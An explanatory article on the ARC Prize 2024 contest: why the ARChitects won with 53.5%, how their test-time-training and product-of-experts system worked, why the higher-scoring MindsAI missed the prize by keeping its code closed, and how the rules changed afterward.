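# ARC Prize 2024: the ARChitects' winning score of 53.5% and the unclaimed Grand Prize

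## What did ARC Prize 2024 ask for, and how did it end?

ARC Prize 2024 was a public contest that offered $600,000 to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of abstract grid puzzles. No team reached that mark, so the money went unclaimed. The ARChitects (Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann) took first place with a program that scored 53.5%.

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. For several years few people in AI paid it much attention. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, an entrepreneur and head of AI at the software company Zapier, started an annual prize. They held that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn new things as flexibly as people do, had stalled and needed new ideas. They also renamed the collection ARC-AGI. The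 computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in her newsletter post *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that she disliked the change. The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder versions have followed. Reasoning models have since come close to solving all of the original set, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

### An ARC task

A task is a handful of before-and-after pictures. Each picture is a grid of cells in up to ten colours, anywhere from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30. Chollet gives a simple example in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC. Every input grid has a red object and a blue object some distance apart, and in the matching output grid the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver works out the unstated rule from the pairs (3.3 per task on average), then gets one more input grid, the test input, without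 its output.

The solver has to choose the missing output's height and width and fill in every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. In the 2024 contest, a program could submit two guesses for each test input and got credit if either matched exactly. Chollet's original rules allowed three guesses, to account for entry mistakes and slightly ambiguous tasks.

In other tasks, the solver must complete a symmetrical pattern, remove noise from a picture, or extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. Every task is unique, and people designed most of them by hand. Chollet distrusted tasks generated by a computer program, because a contestant who worked out how the program operates could solve them all.

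Chollet designed ARC this way to measure intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. Most AI tests, he argued, measure skill at a job that the developers know in advance, and developers can produce that skill with enough training data or build it into the program. In ARC, the three or so example pairs are the solver's only experience of the rule. The test tasks also have to be new to the program's developers, who could otherwise solve them and write the solutions into the code.

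Prior knowledge is harder to control, because every test requires some. Chollet therefore listed the knowledge ARC assumes and kept it close to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the small set of notions that humans seem to have from birth. A solver needs to see connected cells as an object that persists when noise or another shape covers part of it. It also needs to count and compare quantities up to about ten, and to recognise lines, symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. Some pairs of grids are easier to understand as the start and end of a purposeful action. The tasks use no language or pictures of real things.

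Chollet acknowledged that his list of innate human knowledge might be wrong, because the nature of that knowledge is unsettled. He also acknowledged that ARC, with only 1,000 tasks, might have shortcuts that need no intelligence. He planned public contests on hidden tasks partly because competitors would probably find any such shortcut quickly.

### Which tasks counted

By 2024 ARC-AGI-1 had four parts. Anyone can download the 400 training tasks, which developers can practise on, and the public evaluation set, 400 harder tasks on which researchers test their own systems. The semi-private evaluation set has 100 unpublished tasks. The organisers used it to check commercial models, which meant sending the tasks to the companies that run those models. The private evaluation set, another 100 tasks, stayed on the contest's own machines, and it alone decided the prizes.

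A score on published tasks is weaker evidence, because a program may have trained on them. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann explain in *The LLM ARChitect* that the model behind the ARChitects' contest score had trained on the entire public evaluation set. When ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that runs the contest, announced the winners, it also gave results for programs outside the prize competition. One joint entry by the teams MARA and MIT had solved 62.8% of the public evaluation set but only 47.5% of the semi-private one. Prior exposure may not explain all of that gap. The organisers had anecdotal evidence that the sets were not equally hard for people, and another entrant, Ryan Greenblatt, scored almost the same on both (42% and 43%).

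The half point in 53.5 comes from how the contest scored tasks with more than one test input. Most tasks have only one, but a few have two or three. Guillermo Barbadillo, who finished second, copied the scoring rule into *Business Understanding*, a page of his project notes. The rule allows two guesses for each test input and scores each input separately. A program that gets one of a task's two test inputs right therefore earns half a point, where Chollet's 2019 rules would have given it nothing. Barbadillo's copy is unclear about the averaging, but the totals fit this reading, including a later result of 286.5 tasks out of 400 reported in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025).

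### Time, hardware and money

The contest ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Teams uploaded their code, and Kaggle ran it on the 100 private tasks. Each entry had 12 hours on one machine, or about seven minutes a task, and used about $10 of computing.

The organisers describe the machine as having a single Nvidia P100, a graphics processor of the kind used to run AI programs. Franzen and colleagues used two Nvidia T4 processors and split the tasks between them to save time. Both accounts can be right, since Kaggle offers either set-up.

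The machine also had no internet connection, which ruled out GPT-4, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. These limits drew more complaints than anything else at the launch. ARC Prize (2024) defended them in a post the next day with Chollet's argument that, if efficiency did not matter, a program could succeed by brute-force search, trying enormous numbers of possibilities, "but this is not how humans reason". The internet ban was meant to prevent cheating and keep the hidden tasks secret. The organisers also conceded that they had to choose some starting point and that hosting on Kaggle imposed its own cost limits. They had already loosened the terms of the previous contest, which allowed five hours on a weaker processor, and whose best program had used all five. People who wanted to try the big commercial models could use a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub,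 which allowed internet access and roughly a thousand times the computing budget but offered no prize money.

Most of the prize money depended on reaching 85%. The Grand Prize was ultimately $600,000, though Mitchell gave it as $500,000 when she wrote about the launch. Another $50,000 went to the five best eligible scores, whatever they were, and $75,000 to the best papers. Teams had to publish their code to receive any prize money. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) lists 24 November as the deadline for doing so and 6 December as the date for announcing the winners.

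### Why 85%, and how people do

In a post after the launch, ARC Prize called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered figures as high as 95 to 100%. They settled on 85% partly because of existing research and partly as a compromise that was high enough to count ARC-AGI as solved while allowing for flaws in the puzzles.

The same post corrected a mistake the organisers had made at the launch, when they presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. The published research had tested people only on the training tasks, which are easier. That research was probably a 2021 experiment in which people solved 83.8% of 40 training tasks; LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *H-ARC* as the main earlier estimate. The mistake persisted in Barbadillo's notes, which he began that summer and which open with a description of the challenge in which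 humans "easily score 85%".

Better estimates of human performance now exist, but they vary widely. Two people who tested the private evaluation set scored 97% and 98%. In the largest study of people on ARC, LeGris and colleagues found that the average participant solved 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks with two guesses. So 85% is well below the two testers' scores but far above the average participant's.

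Much of the difference probably comes from who took the test and why. For the evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues recruited 946 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person got $10, with a possible $1 bonus, and five tasks drawn at random, so about ten people attempted each task. About a third of the participants solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter quit before the end. To check how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the average as if the quitters had failed all their remaining tasks, and then as if they had solved them all. This gave a range of 52.4% to 65.4%, so dropouts cannot account for the gap to 97%. The average reflects how paid online workers typically perform at that rate of pay, and the researchers themselves warn against reading it as a measure of human ability.

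For 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks, at least one of the ten or so people who tried found the answer within two guesses. That figure pools a group's results, whereas the two testers scored 97% and 98% individually. Two testers are also a tiny sample, and they worked on different tasks, which may not have been equally hard. The figures support the claim that people can solve nearly all the puzzles, but they give no particular support for setting the threshold at 85%.

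### The final ranking

In all, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. The prizes for the highest scores went as follows.

| Place | Team | Score on the private evaluation set | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI scored higher than any of these teams, at 55.5%, but kept its code private and so could not win. The ARChitects finished more than 13 points ahead of the next team below them. Their program retrained a language model on the hidden tasks' own examples during the 12 hours. Their write-up also earned $2,500 as a runner-up in the paper awards, where the $50,000 first prize went to a study of two contrasting ways to solve ARC tasks.

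The scores were high compared with earlier years. The first Kaggle contest on ARC, in 2020, ended with a best score of 20%. By the end of 2023, after two more contests that Chollet ran with the Swiss laboratory Lab42, the record was 33% (34% in the organisers' launch-week post). After rising about 13 points in three years, the record rose 22.5 points in five months in 2024, and even the programs in fourth and fifth place beat the old record.

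## How did the ARChitects' system solve the puzzles?

The ARChitects built their program around a language model, which takes a sequence of text units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The model writes out the missing grid one cell at a time, without first writing down a rule. Researchers call this transduction. The alternative, induction, is to find a program that reproduces the examples and then run it on the test input. Franzen and colleagues describe only transduction in their 2024 report on the entry and in their 2025 conference paper, where induction appears only as other people's work. The contest's organisers therefore appear to have been mistaken when they counted the ARChitects among the teams that combined the two.

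The 2024 report describes the contest entry. The 2025 paper describes a later version that solved 71.6% of the public evaluation set, and it gives much fuller measurements of each step. The later version works as follows.

### Turning grids into text

To represent the puzzle in which a red object moves until it touches a blue one, the program gives each colour a digit and writes the grids row by row, with one token per cell and another to end each row. If black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2, a row of the input might read 2001 and the same row of the output 0021. A full 30-by-30 grid takes about 930 tokens.

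The model originally had a vocabulary of more than 120,000 tokens, some of which stand for two or three digits at once. The row 2001 might therefore become "200" and "1", which hides that it has four cells. Franzen and colleagues cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens to avoid this: ten digits, 48 letters, the end-of-row token and five markers, such as those for the start of an input or the end of an output. (The download page for the contest model, *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-ARChitects-Full-bnb-4bit*, lists 77.) The cut also made the model smaller, because it stores a list of numbers for every token.

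The program puts the alphabet, in capitals and then in lower case, before the first example. The letters contain no information about the puzzle, yet adding them slightly improved the results. The team guesses that the model learns to use the extra tokens as working space.

### Training on RE-ARC

The team started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, which did best of the models they tried. This Nvidia model has about 8 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It needed far more examples than the 400 training tasks provide, at about three per task. The extra examples came from RE-ARC, a collection of programs that Hodel describes in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024).

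For each of the 400 tasks, Hodel wrote a generator that produces new examples of the same rule. It randomly chooses whatever the rule leaves open, such as the grid's height and width or the number and shape of the objects. Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples. Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task, a second program that applies the rule to an input grid, so that users can throw out any generated example on which the two programs disagree. The verifiers also reproduce the original examples in all but 11 tasks. Hodel could not guarantee that people would find every generated example solvable, because a few example pictures never fully define the "true" rule behind them.

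In 2025, the team used only RE-ARC for first-stage training because it supplies new examples without adding new rules. Other collections of ARC-like puzzles might contain the ideas behind the evaluation tasks, so training on them could make the test easier than Chollet intended.

To save memory, the team trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small pairs of matrices added to each layer. The first stage took 98 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The team trained the model to predict only output grids, starting with the second example pair, because the first output can't be worked out before seeing an example.

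The program also augmented every task by rotating or reflecting the grids into one of eight orientations, swapping colours and shuffling the order of the examples. Each rotation or colour swap has to apply to the whole task. Suppose the rule is that objects fall to the bottom of the grid. Turning only one example on its side would make it contradict the others, but turning them all produces a consistent puzzle in which objects fall sideways.

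### Training on the task itself

After all this, the model solved only 18.3% of the public evaluation set. Test-time training raised that to 44.5%, the largest gain from any step.

When a new task arrives, the program trains the model further, using only the task's example pairs, whose outputs are known. The model predicts the output grids in an augmented version of the examples, and the program adjusts a fresh set of LoRA matrices to make the correct cells more probable. It does this 64 times. Three example pairs can appear in six orders and eight orientations, which makes 48 versions before any colours change. Training takes an average of 51 seconds per task on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. For the next task, the program starts again from the model as it stood after the RE-ARC training.

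An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) suggests that the gain comes from the model picking up something about the correct transformation, not simply getting used to the layout of the task. The researchers trained a different model, with 7 billion weights, on each task's examples in much the same way. When they repeated the training with wrong outputs in the examples but the same structure, the gain vanished. The test was small, with a single run on 40 tasks.

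The ARChitects did not invent test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues used a similar method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), with LoRA and up to 250 training examples made from each task. Researchers were still studying the technique in 2026, when *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* compared training budgets for it on ARC-AGI-1. NVIDIA called it essential for leading ARC results when describing its own team's entry for ARC-AGI-2.

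### Searching for probable answers

The usual ways of getting an answer from the trained model are unreliable. If the program always takes the most probable next token, it gets only one answer, and a single wrong token makes that answer wrong. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may get the same answer several times and miss another that has a 10% chance.

The ARChitects used a depth-first search that finds every answer grid whose probability exceeds a threshold T. A grid's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. None of these is greater than 1, so the product can't rise as the grid gets longer. Once a partial grid falls below T, every completion of it must also be below T, so the program can drop the whole branch without losing any answer above T.

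Suppose the model is certain about the first forty cells, then gives the next one a 60% chance of being red, 35% of being black and 5% of being blue. With T at 9%, the team's usual setting, the program drops blue immediately. It follows red to the end of the grid, then returns to that cell and tries black. It drops black too if later cells reduce that path's probability from 35% to below 9%, a loss of about three-quarters.

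The 9% threshold also limits the search to at most 11 answers per version of a task, because the probabilities of all complete answers cannot add up to more than 100%. The program searches 16 augmented versions of each task and converts the answers back to the original orientation and colours. That allows up to 176 candidates, but the average was 9.3, because the model usually spreads its probability over few answers and the same ones turn up in several versions.

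The different versions help because the model receives a grid as one long line of text. Cells side by side in the grid are also neighbours in the text, but a cell and the one below it are a whole row apart. In their contest report, Franzen and colleagues note that the model gave lower probabilities to solutions with important vertical lines, and that the same task was much easier for the model with rows and columns swapped.

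The search finds every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 9% in any of the 16 versions of a task, but it misses the correct answer if the probability is lower in all of them. Random sampling, with four draws per version, found the correct answer for slightly more tasks (77.3% against 76.0%), but it produced nearly twice as many candidates and took almost 40 hours for the 400 tasks, compared with nine and a half for the search. With fewer wrong answers to sort through, the search led to a better final score, 71.6% against 70.8%.

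Beam search, a standard method that extends several partial answers at once, also reached 71.6% with four beams. It needed nearly 38 hours and about twice the memory, although Franzen and colleagues warn that it ran on different software, which may explain some of the time difference.

### Choosing two answers

The program may submit only two candidates, so it uses the same model to rank them. It applies each of 16 new augmentations separately to both the task and the candidate, and each time it computes the probability that the model gives to the resulting candidate grid. It then multiplies each candidate's 16 probabilities and submits the two candidates with the highest products.

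A model that generates a grid from the top left must produce the first cells before the rest, and it cannot go back to change them. Rotating the grid puts another corner first, so a mistake that seemed plausible in one orientation may get a very low probability in another.

An invented case with three augmentations shows why the program multiplies the probabilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Sum | Product |
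|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.006 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

Adding favours A, which has two very high scores, whereas multiplying favours B because A's one very low score makes its product small. On the public evaluation set, multiplying gave 71.6%, ranking by the lowest of the 16 probabilities gave 68.8%, adding gave 66.6%, and ranking by the highest gave 63.5%. Akyürek and colleagues used votes instead, counting how often each answer appeared within each transformation and then across all of them. Voting doesn't use the probabilities the model assigns to an answer in the versions where it did not generate that answer.

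The method is a product of experts, which Hinton (1999) developed in *Products of Experts* to combine separate models. Each expert can rule out answers that violate its own constraint. The ARChitects use only one model and treat its 16 views of the task as the experts.

Franzen and colleagues also give a theorem in support. Let P be the true probability distribution over answers and P̂ⱼ the model's distribution under augmentation j, with m augmentations in all. The combined distribution is the geometric mean of these, rescaled to add up to 1:

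P̄(s) = (1/Z) × [P̂₁(s) × … × P̂ₘ(s)]^(1/m)

Here s is an answer and Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible answers. Taking the root and dividing by Z leaves the ranking unchanged. The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero for a perfect prediction. When a task has exactly one correct answer, KL is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to it. The theorem is:

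KL(P‖P̄) = average of KL(P‖P̂ⱼ) + log Z, with log Z ≤ 0

The equation follows from taking the logarithm of P̄, which turns the product into an average and leaves Z as a separate term. Z cannot exceed 1 because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1. So the combined prediction is at least as good as the individual predictions are on average, and strictly better whenever they disagree. If the model makes the same mistake on every version of the puzzle, log Z is zero and combining the predictions doesn't help.

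The theorem does not guarantee that the combination beats the best single augmentation. Suppose the invented case has a third candidate, C, which takes all the remaining probability under the three augmentations: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.68. Z is then about 0.72, and the combined probabilities are 25% for A, 42% for B and 33% for C. If B is correct, the average error is 1.20 and the combined error is 0.88. If A is correct, the theorem still holds, with an average error of 1.71 and a combined error of 1.38. But the first augmentation alone gave A 60%, an error of only 0.51, while the combination ranks A last and so leaves it out of the two guesses.

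The theorem also does not explain why multiplying beat adding. In *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, Heskes points out that ordinary averaging, too, does at least as well as the average expert. He also names the product's main weakness, that a single expert can rule out an answer by giving it zero probability, whatever probabilities the others assign. The case for multiplying in ARC is therefore the measured five-point gain.

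That gain fits Franzen and colleagues' broader finding, reported on their project page, that their models are better at evaluating solutions than at generating them. When the correct answer was among the candidates, the program submitted it about 94% of the time. Without test-time training, the method also solved 53% of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and it picked the correct solution every time the search had found it.

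### What each step added, and the cost

Franzen and colleagues tested the system on the public evaluation set after adding each step, using both the Nvidia model and a smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B.

| Steps included | Nvidia model, 8 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| RE-ARC training only | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| + test-time training | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| + 16 augmentations | 62.5% | 52.9% |
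| + product of experts | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| + depth-first search | 71.6% | 61.4% |

In the third row, the program generates one answer for each of 16 versions of the task and submits the two with the highest probabilities. Most of the improvement came from the steps up to this point. With the Nvidia model, test-time training added 26 points and the augmentations added 18, while the two more elaborate steps together added nine.

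These last two steps depend on each other, because extra candidates help little unless the program can tell which one is right. When the team ranked candidates by their highest single probability, replacing token-by-token guessing with the search raised the score by only 0.2 points, from 63.3% to 63.5%. With the product of experts, the same replacement raised it by four points.

The full system took 20 hours and 50 minutes to run the 400 tasks on one RTX 4090, or about three minutes a task. At the team's assumed rental price of 36 cents an hour, that is about 2 cents a task. This excludes the 98 hours of initial training, which was a one-time cost.

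### The version that won the contest

The contest entry used the same sequence of steps with different data and settings.

| | Contest entry, November 2024 | Conference paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | RE-ARC, ConceptARC and the public evaluation set | RE-ARC |
| Test-time training | Half the hidden tasks together, four passes | Each task separately, 64 steps |
| LoRA rank (size of the added matrices) at test time | 64 | 32 |
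| Augmented versions searched | 8 to 16, depending on the run | 16 |
| Search threshold | Up to 20% | 9% |
| Hardware at test time | Two Nvidia T4s | One Nvidia RTX 4090 |
| Score | 53.5% (private evaluation set) | 71.6% (public evaluation set) |

The contest model, Nemo-full, trained on about 368,000 examples, counting augmented versions, and 51,200 of these came from the public evaluation set. On its code page, *arc prize 2024*, the team identifies Nemo-full as the model that scored 53.5%. The 2025 model trained on neither the public evaluation set nor ConceptARC, a separate collection of 176 ARC-like tasks, so the team could test it on both. It solved 73.3% of ConceptARC.

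The 12-hour limit explains much of the rest of the system's design. Franzen and colleagues estimate that test-time training alone took five hours and 20 minutes, even with both processors. Adding a separate round of training for each task raised the score slightly, but they dropped it because the gain was too small for the time it took.

A higher search threshold also saved time and led to a better score on the hidden tasks. A later contestant reran the code and reported in *Iteration 1. Architects baseline* (2025) that raising the threshold from 10% to 50% cut the time for generating answers by 61% to 79% on each of four processors.

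By the time the contest closed, the team had also trained a model on a further 200,000 puzzles from ARC-Heavy, a collection that other researchers had generated with language models. This model scored 56.5% on the private evaluation set, one percentage point more than MindsAI, but the run finished after the deadline and did not count.

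## Why did the team with the highest score not win?

MindsAI kept its code private, and ARC Prize paid only teams that published theirs within two weeks of the contest closing. First place therefore went to the ARChitects, who had scored two percentage points lower.

### What teams had to publish

The day after the launch, ARC Prize said that teams had to put fully reproducible methods and code into the public domain to claim any prize money. When submissions closed, it added that entries without published code would not appear on the final leaderboard either.

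For the following year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) required teams to release everything they had written themselves under licences such as CC0 or MIT-0, which let anyone copy, change or sell the code without crediting its authors. Other people's code in an entry needed only an ordinary open-source licence, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3.

The organisers wanted the prize to encourage open research because industry laboratories had mostly stopped publishing their most advanced work. For the same reason, if someone reached the Grand Prize threshold of 85% in private, the contest would continue until somebody reproduced the result openly.

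### MindsAI's record and its decision

MindsAI, the team that outscored the ARChitects, consisted of Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel in 2024. Hodel had also written RE-ARC, a published set of puzzle generators that the ARChitects used to train their winning model.

The team had been using test-time training on ARC since 2023. Cole and Osman (2025) report in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* that an early version of their method won the 2023 ARCathon, the contest that Chollet ran with Lab42. They say they were the first to make the technique work on ARC, though they don't claim to have invented it. They regard later ARC research, including the study of induction and transduction that won the top paper prize in 2024, as building on their work.

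MindsAI had raised the record from 33% to 41% by about the sixth week of the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3*. The team finished at 55.5%. The newsletter also directed readers to a podcast interview in which the team discussed its approach, so other contestants could learn the main idea during the contest, though they didn't have the code or the training data.

Osman discussed the entry again in *Test-Time Adaptation*, a podcast interview released in March 2025. According to one summary, he said the $25,000 first prize was not enough to justify sharing the full system. By then, Tufa Labs, a Zurich research company, had acquired the team.

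### How MindsAI's system worked

MindsAI used LongT5, a language model with an encoder that reads the whole puzzle and a decoder that writes the answer. In the encoder, every token can draw on every other token, including later ones. The ARChitects' model reads in only one direction, so it processes an example's input grid without information from the matching output. Cole and Osman compared their model with one-directional models of similar size, and theirs performed substantially better. They suspect that reading in both directions was the main cause, but they could not run the experiments needed to separate its effect from those of other design differences.

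Before the contest, the team trained the model on ordinary language tasks, computer code and many artificial ARC puzzles. The team made some of these puzzles by randomly combining functions from small programming languages for manipulating grids. The model had to predict both the output grid and the names of the functions, which worked better than training on either alone. The team also included more information in the puzzles than was needed to solve them, because when a puzzle's rule was ambiguous, the model tended to learn a fixed way of resolving the ambiguity and then apply it instead of using the examples.

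MindsAI's test-time training was much like the ARChitects', but it adjusted all of the model's weights, not just small added matrices. The program chose its answers by voting among its solutions to several rotated and reflected versions of the task, instead of multiplying probabilities. Cole and Osman argue that voting works because a grid can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so wrong answers rarely agree.

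They tested three sizes of the model on the private evaluation set, with two hours on a single P100 processor:

| Model | No additions | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about a tenth of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about a tenth of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Test-time training added 26 points to the base model's score, about as much as it added to the ARChitects' score on the public evaluation set. The large model scored higher than the base model before test-time training, but 13 points lower afterward. Cole and Osman conclude that long training on ARC puzzles beforehand makes test-time training more effective. That is plausible, but the base and large models differ in both size and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier training. Size also mattered.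 Of the two models trained on a tenth of the data, the large one scored more than twice as high as the small one after test-time training.

The 2024 contest version had further optimisations and more ARC training. Cole and Osman report a best score of 58% for it, while the official score is 55.5%. The higher figure may come from a run that finished too late to count, as the ARChitects' 56.5% did, but that is a guess.

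### What a two-point lead is worth

The private evaluation set has only 100 tasks, and another 100 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. For a program that solves about 54.5% of such tasks, the usual size of this chance variation (the standard error) is

√(0.545 × 0.455 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. The gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects was two.

This calculation treats each score separately, although both programs attempted the same tasks. A fairer comparison counts only the tasks that exactly one program solved. Suppose there were 20 of these, and MindsAI solved 11 and the ARChitects nine. If the programs were equally good, each task would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses give a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. The most favourable case for MindsAI is that it solved everything the ARChitects solved and two more tasks. But two coin tosses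 come out the same way half the time, so even this would be very weak evidence that its method was better.

### Was the rule a good one?

The best argument for the rule is what happened in 2025, when the contest moved to the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give the final ranking:

| Place | Team | Score on the ARC-AGI-2 private evaluation set |
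|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and added a lot of synthetic training data. It spent about 20 cents on computing per task. The ARChitects had moved to a different kind of model, which starts from a grid of hidden cells and fills them in over repeated passes instead of writing them in a fixed order. They improved substantially on their old system but finished 7.5 points behind NVARC.

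It is hard to say how much the published code contributed to NVARC's score. The new training data clearly mattered, and a company with Nvidia's resources could probably have written its own version of test-time training, since the idea was already public. Still, the rule gave every team in 2025 a working program to start from, and another contestant besides NVARC used it, rerunning the ARChitects' code as a baseline. MindsAI's 2024 program was not available to other teams.

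The argument against the rule is that it was supposed to bring the best methods into the open, but in 2024 the highest-scoring program stayed private. The list of winners also understates the record score by two percentage points, although that matters little given the margin of error.

The more serious objection is that the prize was too small to persuade the teams it most needed to reach. At the launch, critics had said that $1 million was very little compared with the value of AGI. ARC Prize replied that a small sum could have a large effect by making more researchers aware of the problem. That may be true, but awareness does not give a company a reason to share a valuable method with its competitors. And with the Grand Prize out of reach, a team could win only $25,000 for the top score.

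The organisers largely accepted this point. When they announced the winners, they reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI. They conceded that the incentive to publish was "not quite compatible with these types of teams", giving MindsAI as an example, and promised to redesign the leaderboards for 2025 to include them.

### How the rules changed

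In 2024, teams could see their scores on the private evaluation set before deciding whether to publish. In 2025, ARC Prize required teams to publish before they received their official scores on that set. The standings during the contest used the semi-private evaluation set. The organisers scored entries on the private set only once, at the end, which also made it harder for teams to tune their programs to the hidden tasks. Anyone who wanted to keep a system closed could still use a separate leaderboard that offered no prizes.

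Under these rules, a team with closed code cannot get an official private score, so no team can again post the highest score and miss the prize for keeping its code closed, as happened in 2024. A company that cares little about the ranking still has as much reason as before to keep its code secret.

MindsAI entered again in 2025, now as part of Tufa Labs, and this time it published its solution. A new rule required it to release its code before it knew its final position. It finished third and won $5,000, a fifth of what it had passed up the year before. The new rule and the change of ownership may each have influenced the decision to publish, but the timing alone can't show that either did.

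In 2025 a different team, Giotto.ai, was missing from the final winners. A leaderboard that ARC Prize published for that contest has Giotto.ai first with 27.08%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.94% and MindsAI with 15.42%. NVARC is not among the five teams listed, so the leaderboard probably dates from before the end of the contest. Giotto.ai may have scored lower on the private set, but it would have had to lose more than three-quarters of its score to drop out of the top five. The largest fall among the teams on both lists was Barbadillo's, from 11.94% to 6.53%, a little under half. It seems more likely that Giotto.ai did not complete the process or was not eligible. The two lists don't show whether it refused to publish, as MindsAI had.

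For 2026 the organisers increased both the penalty for not publishing and the prize for the highest score. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a team that qualifies for a prize but does not publish is removed from the competition. The highest score now earns $75,000, three times the 2024 amount, and the score awards extend to eighth place. The "Grand Prize" is now a $275,000 award for the best written account of a solution, with all the code attached, while the first eligible program to reach 85% earns a separate $150,000 bonus.

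The organisers also began to award prizes for the best open-source entries while a contest was still under way. A new track, ARC-AGI-3, offered two rounds of these prizes. In it, programs have to discover the rules of small video-game-like worlds by playing. ARC Prize (2026) announced that Tufa Labs, the company that had acquired MindsAI, took first place in the first round.

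## Why did every entry fall short of 85%, and what has passed it since?

The 2024 programs fell short of 85% mainly because, on too many tasks, they never produced the right answer at all. The hidden tasks were probably also harder than the public ones teams used for testing. More computing power would have raised scores, but only slowly with the methods of the time. Six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3 model passed 85% on other hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost far beyond the contest's limits. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% under contest rules on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

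### Would more computing have been enough?

The contest's side leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, is a rough test. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about a thousand times what an entry used on Kaggle. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024*, gives the final scores. The last four rows show commercial models given one attempt and a standard prompt.

| Entry | Semi-private evaluation set | Public evaluation set |
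|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 43% | 42% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |

Berman's program had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short Python programs for each task and revise the best ones over several rounds. He scored 53.6%, 0.1 percentage points more than the ARChitects. ARC Prize (2024) called it surprising that scores on the two leaderboards had risen so closely together. The organisers took this as a sign that beating ARC-AGI might not need massive computing power.

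The comparison is loose, though, because the two leaderboards used different hidden tasks. The side leaderboard also had no prizes, so it may have attracted less effort. Entrants who relied on a commercial model couldn't easily retrain it on each task, and that retraining gave the ARChitects their largest single gain.

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task, ran them on the example pairs and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. The organisers also estimated that a system like this could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars per 100 tasks. If "thousands" means 5,000, the number of programs would have to double about 14 times to gain the remaining 42 points, or three points per doubling. The gain per doubling would probably shrink, because the tasks still unsolved at each stage tend to be the hardest.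 Even on the organisers' figures, Greenblatt's method would have needed hundreds of times the side leaderboard's budget.

### Finding answers and choosing between them

The ARChitects' method gained even less from a longer search. Their program keeps every answer grid whose probability exceeds a threshold T, so a lower threshold means more computing and more candidates. Franzen and colleagues measured the effect on the public evaluation set with their 2025 version:

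| Threshold T | Coverage (correct answer among the candidates) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.5% | 83.5% | 71.8% |

With the lower threshold, the program found the correct answer for 30 more of the 400 tasks, but its final score rose by only about one task. The model had assigned low probabilities to these extra correct answers, and the same model then had to pick them out from many more wrong ones. The program submitted 94% of the correct answers it found with the higher threshold, but only 86% with the lower one.

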